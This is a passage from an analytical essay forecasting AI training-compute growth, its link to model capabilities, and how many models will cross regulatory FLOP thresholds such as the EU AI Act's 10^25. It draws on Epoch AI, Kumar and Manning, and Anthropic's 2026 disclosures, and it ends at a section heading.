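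Starting from Grok 4, the trend predicts that the largest run will reach 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP by early December 2026 if compute grows 4x per year, or about 5 × 10^27 if it grows 5x. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about a seventh of the first figure and a tenth of the second. Grok 4 used only 1.4 times as much compute as Grok 3, so the known record had barely grown in 19 months.

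Epoch AI's dashboard still gave growth of 5x per year in November 2026. This is consistent with the above because the rate is an average since 2020 and leaves out models without a compute estimate. If developers stop disclosing enough to estimate their models' compute, the fitted line stays the same whether or not their training runs are growing.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Hardware has come much closer to expectations than the known training runs have. The best example is the forecast behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) projected that each year chips would become 1.35x more efficient and manufacturers would produce 1.65x more of them, so the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.25x per year. Dean also expected the leading company's share to rise 1.5x per year, so its compute would grow 3.4x per year.

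Dean's projections for the first year were close. Dean forecast 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated about 20 million. For OpenAI, Dean started from 460,000 at the end of 2024. Growth of 3.4x gives 1.6 million a year later, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 million.

The same growth would give the leading company about 5.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Dean expected training runs to take about a fifth of its compute by 2027. Running that fifth for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation yields

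(1.06 × 10^6) × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP,

almost the same as the 4x curve from Grok 4. The scenario itself went further. Its fictional leading company already had a public model trained with 10^27 FLOP in late 2025 and was building data centres for a run of 10^28. No known model had reached even the lower figure by September 2026. The chips seem to have arrived roughly on time, so the shortfall comes either from how developers have used them or from how little they have disclosed.

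### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Sam McCandlish stated that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP each, which is some evidence of how developers used their chips. A LessWrong thread started by backslashN quotes part of the original wording, "Most of the Claude models we released this year", and adds that many used considerably less. According to the thread, McCandlish later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training.

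Most of Anthropic's 2026 models could be below 10^26 FLOP even if the flagship models were well above it, because the releases include small models such as Haiku 5.5. Vladimir_Nesov makes this point in the thread and thinks that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov considers a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5. If that is about right, even Anthropic's larger models used less compute than Grok 4.

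It is also unclear what counts as one model's compute. Nesov suspects that Anthropic made some of its later models by training earlier ones further, so a later model's total would depend on whether it includes the earlier run. Epoch AI raises a similar problem for models trained on text written by a larger model, where it is debatable whether the smaller model's total should include the compute for the larger one.

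Anthropic had corrected outside estimates before. In March 2025 it told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a note reproduced by Willison, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI used that cost to estimate the model's training compute at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. On the central estimate, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most three times as much compute, whereas the 5x-per-year trend would have predicted nearly nine times as much by the middle of 2026.

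#### What this means for estimates from benchmarks

McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train Anthropic's models. For example, Nesov had estimated about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models, which is at least three times the actual figure for any of them that the statement covers. Estimates based on benchmark scores are also likely to be too high as training methods improve, which is why Epoch AI did not use them for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

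The method can also underestimate compute. It gave 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, less than a third of the current estimate. GPT-4.5 had a large pretraining run and little of the new post-training, so it scored poorly for its compute. Benchmark scores become a less reliable guide to total compute as developers divide it between pretraining and post-training in different ways.

These errors do not affect the record, because Epoch AI estimated Grok 3 and Grok 4 from information about xAI's hardware. They matter more for models just below the record. Epoch AI's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4 (2025) is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, based on a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. McCandlish's statement does not cover that model, but it makes the lower half of the range seem more plausible. It also weakens the argument that a very capable new model must have taken a record amount of compute.

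### Has the trend bent, or are larger runs on their way?

The simplest reading of the evidence is that growth in training compute has slowed. The compute of the largest known run has hardly risen since February 2025, and at least one leading developer has advanced the frontier of ability with much smaller runs and may keep doing so. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks better algorithms could let a developer stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. If he is right, the main commercial reason for ever larger runs has weakened.

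Developers may also delay larger runs deliberately. Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Six weeks alone would make little difference, since compute that grows 5x per year increases by a factor of only 1.2 in that time. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits on pretraining loss and other measurements. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers a version in which developers would train no model with a loss below the limit for at least a few months. A limit like that would probably delay record runs, and the delay could not be predicted by extrapolating from past growth.

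There is also a good case that larger runs are only delayed. The chip shortage that constrained OpenAI in early 2025 has eased. In about a week, Colossus 2 could now supply the 246 million H100-hours used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that larger runs could suddenly return if data centres were built faster than training runs grew. You's forecast at the time was that no new pretraining run would reach 10^27 FLOP until 2027, so the absence of one in 2026 is what he expected.

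Some large runs may already have taken place in private, and the newest evidence for this comes from pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a lower loss has to come from more pretraining compute or better data and methods. 机器之心 cites an analysis by the evaluation organisation METR that found OpenAI's loss has been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026. OpenAI's chart shows a loss of 0.876 for GPT-4.5, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

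This does not settle the question, as a rough calculation shows. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, so going from 0.876 to 0.761 takes about 16 times the compute. That would put GPT-6.2 Astra at 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP, almost exactly on the 4x curve from Grok 4. But this assumes that methods have not improved since GPT-4.5. If better methods cut the compute required threefold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the figure falls to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, no larger than Grok 4. Either figure could be far off, because the 2020 curve describes ordinary text, while OpenAI measures loss on its own code.

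McCandlish's statement supports better methods as the explanation for most of Anthropic's models. An undisclosed record training run is more plausible at OpenAI, for which no comparable statement is public, and at xAI, which has the largest known data centre. Even Grok 4's total training compute is disputed. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI had already completed a 10^27 FLOP run by late 2025, but calls the claim dubious.

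In the series of records used as anchors earlier, which runs from GPT-3 to Grok 4, the largest increase from one record to the next was about eightfold. An eightfold jump from Grok 4 would give 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which would bring the record almost back to the 4x curve if it came in early 2027. Reaching 10^28 FLOP by May 2027, as the 5x curve implies, would take a twentyfold jump or at least two new records in quick succession, unless one of those records has already been set but not disclosed.

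## Does a date for a training budget also give a date for a capability?

A date for a training budget does not by itself give a date for a capability. Many people who use the trend want to know what AI will be able to do by a certain date, so they treat training compute as a stand-in for ability. They take the date of the first 10^28 FLOP run as the date when AI gains the abilities of a 10^28 FLOP model. This requires extra compute to make a model better at predicting text, and better prediction to make it better at useful tasks. There is good evidence for both, at least among models built in the same way. But it also requires a given amount of compute to produce the same ability whenever a developer uses it, and the same compute produces a more capable model every year.

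### Models that differ only in compute

The 2020 scaling law links compute to prediction error, which is not itself an ability anyone uses. The clearest evidence of how compute affects performance on tasks comes from model families, in which one developer trains several sizes of model by nearly the same method.

Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same data, so their training compute is proportional to their parameter counts. Epoch AI scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model scores 115. The 70-billion-parameter model took about nine times as much compute as the smallest model and scores 125, and the 405-billion-parameter model took 51 times as much as the smallest and scores 128. Each score is uncertain by several points or more, but the scores rise with compute, and the gain is smaller between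 the two largest models.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied the same relationship using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They used the Llama 3.1 and Alibaba Qwen 2.5 model families and estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, or 95 percent after they corrected for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. On that slope, ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive.

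Compute is a much poorer guide when the models come from different developers. These three came out in the same month, February 2025:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 141.6 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest score, though it was trained with about a tenth of Grok 3's compute. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so Claude may not have been ahead, but a tenfold advantage in compute did not give Grok 3 a clear lead.

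### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets a developer reach the same performance with less training compute. Researchers often express it through effective compute, which is the physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date:

effective compute = C × a^t

Here C is the physical compute in FLOP, a is the yearly gain in efficiency, and t is the years since the reference date. Suppose efficiency improves 3x per year. A result that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year and 10^26 / 3², or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, in two years. If the largest run follows the 5x-per-year trend, it grows 25-fold over the same two years, and its effective compute grows 25 × 9 = 225-fold.

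The crossing-date formula needs only one more term to allow for this. If T is the compute that an ability would require with the methods of the anchor date, the wait is

t = ln(T / C₀) / (ln(g) + ln(a)) years.

Suppose an ability would have required 10^28 FLOP, about 20 times Grok 4's training compute, with the methods available when Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If compute grows 5x per year and efficiency 3x, the wait is ln 20 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.11 years. A model trained with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP would then have the ability in August 2026, nine months before the first 10^28 FLOP run. If nobody trains a larger model than Grok 4, better methods alone would make the ability possible around the end of March 2028.

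A forecaster who treats the compute date as the date for the ability will therefore tend to predict the ability too late. The calculation also does not show which tasks such a model could do, since nobody trained one with the methods of July 2025.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

Epoch AI estimates that better methods contribute 3x per year to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues use the time horizon to get 3.5x. A horizon that doubles every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, grows 3.3x per year. On their estimate of how the horizon grows with effective compute, this requires effective compute to grow about 14x per year. Growth in training compute supplies about 4x of that, which leaves 3.5x for better methods. They note that this closely matches an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues, which did not include post-training. But the 95 percent confidence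 interval from Whitfill and colleagues runs from 1.9x to 37x. In the example above, going from the low end of that range to the high end, with nothing else changed, moves the date of the ability from November 2026 to February 2026.

Other methods give much higher figures. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and has an ECI of 125.8. DeepSeek-V2, released 14 months later, scores 125.5 and took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or 21 times less. That is a gain in training efficiency of about 14x per year, although GPT-4's compute is a speculative estimate and both scores are uncertain. The same kind of comparison across many models from 2023 to 2025, using Artificial Analysis's benchmark index, gives 16x to 60x per year, depending on how the results are averaged.

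These comparisons measure catch-up, which is how quickly followers can reproduce a leader's results with less compute. Followers know that the result is possible, and they can train on text written by the leader's model. They may also have tuned their models to the benchmarks. None of this helps a leader reach a new level of ability, so catch-up rates are too high for forecasting the frontier. They are more relevant to how soon smaller developers will match today's best models. If the compute required falls 16x per year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP in two years, slightly more than GPT-3's training compute.

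Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, the mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1x at 10^20 FLOP and 4x at 10^25. A researcher who tests the design at the smaller scale would miss most of the benefit. Such innovations become more valuable as runs grow, so some of what looks like algorithmic progress would disappear if runs stopped growing.

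Efficiency also varies between developers at any one time. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online forum post, compares three model families on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Gopher, from 2021, reached the same score as two families from 2023 with roughly a tenth of the compute, and the post finds little in Gopher's published method that explains the difference. An analyst who compared only those models would conclude that methods had got worse.

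Some people think the 3x figure is much too low for the frontier. *My picture of the present in AI*, another forum post, guesses that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60 or 80 percent of overall AI progress. If compute grows 5x per year and efficiency 3x, algorithmic progress accounts for only 41 percent. For it to account for 60 percent, efficiency would have to improve about 11x per year. Nobody has a precise figure, but even the lower estimates are too large to leave out of a forecast more than a few months ahead.

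### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Since 2024, developers have also made models more capable without enlarging the pretraining run. They use reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem in steps, check its work and try another approach when one fails. 机器之心 reports figures that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published in December 2026, which show how much difference this made at OpenAI. A lower loss means better prediction. The AECI is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

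| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict almost equally well but differ by 22 points in ability. GPT-4.5 predicts better than any of them, yet scores below both reasoning models. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. It cautions that Anthropic did not test the two companies' models under identical conditions, though that hardly affects comparisons within one company.

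Reasoning training took little compute at first. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. On the 5x trend, 10 percent more compute is about three weeks of growth. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 equaled about 13 months of progress at the current frontier rate, which Epoch AI puts at 14 ECI points per year.

Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer uses about 40 times as much compute as one that answers immediately, but its training compute is the same either way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 50 on Artificial Analysis's index with reasoning and 41 without. Its ECI score in the earlier table was measured with reasoning on. A forecast of ability therefore has to specify how much compute the model can use per answer, which the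 training trend does not cover.

A forecaster relying on older trends would have missed the effect of these methods. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, although training compute did not grow any faster. The best score was 127 in April 2024 and, at the earlier pace of about 7 points per year, would have reached 150 around mid-2027. GPT-5 reached that score in August 2025, probably with less training compute than GPT-4.5.

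Some of this gain can happen only once. When reasoning training uses about as much compute as pretraining, the compute trend may again become a better guide to capability.

A model's text prediction can also improve much faster than its abilities do. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before, but according to 机器之心, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) did not speed up as much. So even an accurate forecast of pretraining loss would not reliably forecast ability.

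### Could a developer stay at the frontier below 10^26 FLOP?

According to 机器之心, Kaplan also argues in the same December 2026 post that algorithmic progress has been so fast that it now accounts for most of the growth in ability, that total training compute is much less informative about a model than its pretraining loss, and that AI is making research more productive. Kaplan concludes that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research.

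The main evidence is that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, though the strongest may have taken more. In the discussion started by backslashN, Vladimir_Nesov guesses that methods developed since Fable 5 are about three times as efficient. If that guess is right and Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer could now match it with 10^26 FLOP but would need more to match its successor, Fable 5.2.

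A developer that stops scaling up can also fall behind its competitors. Suppose two developers have equally good methods, and one keeps its runs at 10^26 FLOP while the other enlarges them 5x per year. After two years, the second has 25 times as much effective compute. On the slope Whitfill and colleagues estimated, its model can handle tasks about 4.3 times as long, a lead of 15 months at the old seven-month doubling time. The first developer stays level only if it finds better methods faster than its rival, or if the rival stops scaling up too.

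Finding better methods takes compute. Kaplan still describes it as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. Developers' spending supports this. Epoch AI found that the final training runs of released models made up only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. A company could keep its largest training run at 10^26 FLOP for years while its total compute use grew many times over.

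Anthropic's recent progress is consistent with this. In late 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The size of the speed-up is uncertain, with estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

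The cause of the speed-up is disputed, but none of the three explanations below depends on a larger single training run. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts that share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that was still active after METR's report, suggests that Anthropic got the boost from large-scale reasoning training about a year after OpenAI did.

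### What happens to ability if compute growth slows

A forecaster can avoid converting compute to ability by predicting benchmark scores directly from a model's release date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) evaluates some approaches that do this. A line fitted to past scores already includes the effects of more compute and better methods, but extending it assumes that both will continue at the same pace. Whitfill and colleagues built their model to estimate what happens if compute does not continue at that pace.

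In the model, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, A × C, where A is the efficiency of current methods and C is training compute. Efficiency improves through experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve, and λ reflects how much progress extra experiments bring. As long as E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, everything on which the time horizon depends then grows in proportion to that total, so

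future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

with all growth rates in logarithmic terms. Halving the growth of compute, for example from 5x to 2.2x per year, halves the growth of the time horizon, and its doubling time lengthens from 7 months to 14. A slowdown has this large an effect because it reduces training compute and also slows the search for better methods.

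Whitfill and colleagues' projection uses OpenAI's own forecast of its spending on compute, as reported by the news site The Information. In the projection, the company's compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. Models reach 50 percent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would on the simple trend. For 80 percent reliability on these tasks, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they require comes after the slowdown.

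The delays could be even longer, because the Llama and Qwen data show some sign that returns diminish as compute rises. When Whitfill and colleagues included this in the model, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability increased from two years to seven.

The model's assumption of steady past growth is questionable because Epoch AI found that the time horizon began to grow about 40 percent faster in October 2024. If reasoning training caused this, capability can grow faster without a matching increase in compute, and the fixed ratio between the two is less reliable.

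The result depends most on the assumption that compute, not labour, limits research. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods ever faster without additional hardware. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown 1.6x per year, and the result barely changed. In that version, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

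With AI researchers, a slowdown in compute growth could delay capabilities much less than the main projection implies, or not at all. Suppose AI assistance made the effective amount of research labour grow tenfold each year. With the other estimates unchanged, the time horizon would grow slightly faster with compute growing 2.2x per year than it does with human researchers alone and compute growing 5x per year.

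## How many models will be above a legal threshold, and by when?

A regulator has to plan for how many models will cross the threshold, as well as when the first one will, because its workload depends on that number. To estimate it, a forecaster needs both the trend in the largest training run and the distribution of models below the record, since most models use less compute than the record, some slightly less and others thousands of times less.

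Each additional model above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP brings duties for its developer and work for the regulator. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission's AI Office discusses compliance with them, and since August 2026 it can also demand information, ask for access to a model and issue fines. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

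Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. In mid-2025, Epoch AI knew of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, fewer than one per member of that unit. One projection for the end of 2028 has a median of 165 such models, or about four per member at the unit's current size.

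A regulator's work may not grow quite as fast as the number of models, because it can discuss several models with the same company. Twelve developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A forecast of the number of developers would therefore be useful too, and Epoch AI lists it as a priority for future work.

### Dividing up the world's AI compute

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, begin with the compute for all AI work and divide it into smaller and smaller parts:

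1. Total AI compute grows about 4.1x per year.
2. A share of the total goes to training, and the rest to other uses such as inference.
3. The largest run takes a share of the training compute, which determines the size of the year's largest model.
4. Models of different sizes share the training compute, and the amount at each size determines how many models there are.

An example with invented shares makes the last two steps clearer. Suppose that developers use 5 × 10^26 FLOP for training in one year and the largest run takes 20 percent of it, or 10^26 FLOP. The rest is divided as follows:

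| Size compared with the largest run | Share of training compute | Average model (FLOP) | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest run | 20% | 10^26 | 1 |
| 10% to 100% | 60% | 3 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 1% to 10% | 18% | 3 × 10^24 | 30 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 2% | 3 × 10^23 | 33 |

In the second row, for example, dividing 3 × 10^26 FLOP among models that average 3 × 10^25 FLOP each gives ten models. The smallest models are the most numerous, even though they use hardly any of the compute.

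Giving the largest training run a larger share of total compute has opposite effects on the count, because it raises the record but leaves less compute for other models. Two forecasters who agree on total compute can therefore still disagree about how many models will be above a threshold if they assume different shares.

Kumar and Manning project these totals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Median number of models | 90% CI |
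|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Raising the threshold tenfold only halves the count, because many of the models that pass the lower threshold also pass the higher one once the frontier is far beyond both. The difference was much larger in April 2025, when 10^26 FLOP was still close to the frontier. Kumar and Manning cite estimates that about 30 models were then above 10^25 FLOP and only two were above 10^26.

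The assumed 4.1x annual growth in total compute may be too high. The computing capacity of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5x per year, according to Epoch AI, and the world's total capacity tripled in 2025. Over four years, total compute would grow 283-fold at 4.1x per year but 81-fold at 3x. If every run in 2028 were therefore 3.5 times smaller, and a tenfold difference in compute still halved the count, the median number of models above 10^26 FLOP would fall from 81 to about 55. This rough estimate is still within Kumar and Manning's range.

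### Epoch AI's three scenarios

Epoch AI's May 2025 projection works in the other direction, starting from the largest run. Three of its six inputs determine the size of that run: investment in the hardware, computing speed per dollar and the length of training. The other three determine how many models there are and how far each one is below the record:

- the total number of notable models per year;
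- the number with more than a tenth of the record's compute;
- the historical distribution of compute across models.

To build the distribution, Epoch AI fitted a trend line to notable models from 2010 to 2024 and measured how far each model was above or below it. It rescaled these distances so that the largest run had a value of 1, and reshaped the top of the distribution to match the assumed number of models near the record. It then drew each year's models at random from the distribution and counted those above each threshold.

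The three scenarios differ in investment, the total number of models and the number near the record:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models per year by 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the record in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
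| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction, but disappointing progress then keeps investment flat. The median scenario extends past trends. The aggressive scenario assumes that investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and that many developers can afford training runs close to the record size.

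Epoch AI also checked whether the world could supply enough power to train all these models. The first versions of its scenarios needed too much, so it cut the cost of the 2030 cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario and from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Training in the aggressive scenario still needs about 700 gigawatts in 2030, which Epoch AI considers plausible but unlikely. The aggressive count is therefore closer to an upper limit than to one of three equally likely outcomes.

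In the first few years, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP depends heavily on how many developers are close to the training-compute record. By 2030, 10^26 FLOP is about average for a notable model in the projection, so the total number of models matters much more. The distribution of compute across models matters throughout, and its shape varies so much from year to year that using the shape from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the counts by up to a factor of two.

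The total number of models is one of the projection's weaker inputs. In the median scenario, it grows 18 percent per year, the average rate since 2010, but the number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI thinks this decline is mostly due to missing data. Small models can take years to collect enough citations to qualify as notable, and developers now publish fewer details. Some of the decline could be real, in which case the projection would be too high.

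### The two projections at the end of 2028

Epoch AI's results can be compared with Kumar and Manning's by interpolation. Epoch AI's median scenario has 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028 and 235 by 2030. If these are totals for the start of each year, an exponential curve between them gives 137 models at the end of 2028, and a straight line gives 158. Epoch AI describes its counts as accelerating but more slowly than an exponential, so the figure should be between 137 and 158.

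That is nearly twice Kumar and Manning's median of 81, and close to or just above the top of their 90% CI. Faster growth in compute explains only a little of the gap. Epoch AI's median is based on the largest run growing 4.6x per year, which after four years makes it only 1.6 times larger than it would be at 4.1x per year. The two methods differ mainly in how many models they predict well below the record.

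The history of a lower threshold gives some idea of which is more realistic. When GPT-3 came out in 2020, 10^23 FLOP was the frontier. Epoch AI found two models above that level in 2020, and more than 40 released in 2023. By May 2025, five years after GPT-3, 84 notable models had compute estimates above it. Grok 3 crossed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, so the same pace would put about 84 such models above 10^26 in early 2030.

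The median scenario has 235 models by then. If the number of new models grows 18 percent per year, it will be 2.3 times higher after five years, and 235 divided by 2.3 is about 100, which is close to 84. The median scenario is therefore consistent with what happened at 10^23 FLOP only if the number of notable models starts growing again. If that number stays level, a count between the conservative and median scenarios is more likely.

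### Models that the projections miss

Those 84 models are among at least 324 known models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of the notable ones had a specific compute estimate. Epoch AI concludes that its projections could be too low by a factor of four or more for thresholds two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier.

Counting only notable models makes little difference near the record, where almost every model is notable, but it could matter a lot by 2030. In the median scenario, the largest run will by then be more than 1,000 times above 10^26 FLOP. If Epoch AI's projection misses the same share of models at 10^26 FLOP as it did at 10^23, the 235 notable models would correspond to more than 900 models in total. A regulator whose rule applies to every model above the threshold should plan with the larger number in mind.

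The count also leaves out models that nobody has made public, which are more likely to be small ones.

### What counts as one model

Developers often release several versions of a model that share the same pretraining, and Epoch AI's projection counts these as one model. For example, DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training its earlier model V3, so the two count as one. All versions of GPT-4o also count as one.

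A law may count models differently. Epoch AI cites guidelines for the EU's AI Act under which a modified model counts as a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Early reasoning training, such as o1's, used well below a third. As developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, more of their updates could exceed that threshold, which would raise the legal count even without any new pretraining.

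Epoch AI's own lists may not always follow this rule. Its mid-2025 list has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the projection's rule would count all three entries as one model.

### How the method does on past data

To test its projection, Epoch AI used only data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would be above each of several thresholds in 2024. Across the four highest thresholds, the predictions were off by an average of five models. With data only up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5 models.

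These are fairly good results for a five-year forecast over a period when the field changed so much. But an error of five models is much more serious for a threshold that only a few models pass than for one that dozens pass, and the average error doesn't distinguish between the two. The backtest also gives no evidence about whether the investment scenarios are realistic, because Epoch AI extended the past trend in training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment and hardware.

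### How many models are above the thresholds now?

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list includes 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. This count is an overestimate in one sense, but it is also a minimum because it excludes 22 models that Epoch AI believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. If all 22 were above it, the total would be 55.

Some of the 33 models may be below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Eight have no compute figure, and Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Three of the eight are video generators, which Epoch AI compared with Meta's Movie Gen. That model took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train and produced less impressive results. Of the 25 models with a figure, 13 are below 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so an overestimate by a factor of three would put any of them under the threshold.

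Some of these decisions are close, such as the one about Inflection-2.5, a language model from the company Inflection. Inflection reported using 40 percent of GPT-4's training compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and below the threshold. But Inflection-2.5 did better than Inflection-2, whose reported compute was 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 used at least that much.

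The number has probably grown a lot since then. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). This is in line with Kumar and Manning's projection. Going from 30 models in April 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028 takes growth of about 1.6x per year, which would give about 65 models in December 2026.

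#### Fewer known models above 10^26 FLOP than Epoch AI projected

Four known models have central estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above this threshold by the start of 2027 in its median scenario and 10 in its conservative one, so the known count is well below both.

Secrecy explains part of the shortfall. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 models may all have passed 10^26 FLOP, which would bring the total to around ten. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers may have others. But Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. This also counts against the median scenario, because one of the leading developers added fewer models to the total than its abilities would suggest.

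A total of around ten models would fit Kumar and Manning's lower projection better, because growth at a constant percentage rate from two models in April 2025 to 81 at the end of 2028 gives about ten in December 2026. Their range is therefore a more reasonable starting point than Epoch AI's median for planning over the next two years, although the evidence is too incomplete to reject either.

Epoch AI expected the first models above 10^27 FLOP around early 2026, about a year after the first ones above 10^26, and more than 100 by 2030. No known model had reached 10^27 FLOP by September 2026.

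### Thresholds that move with the record

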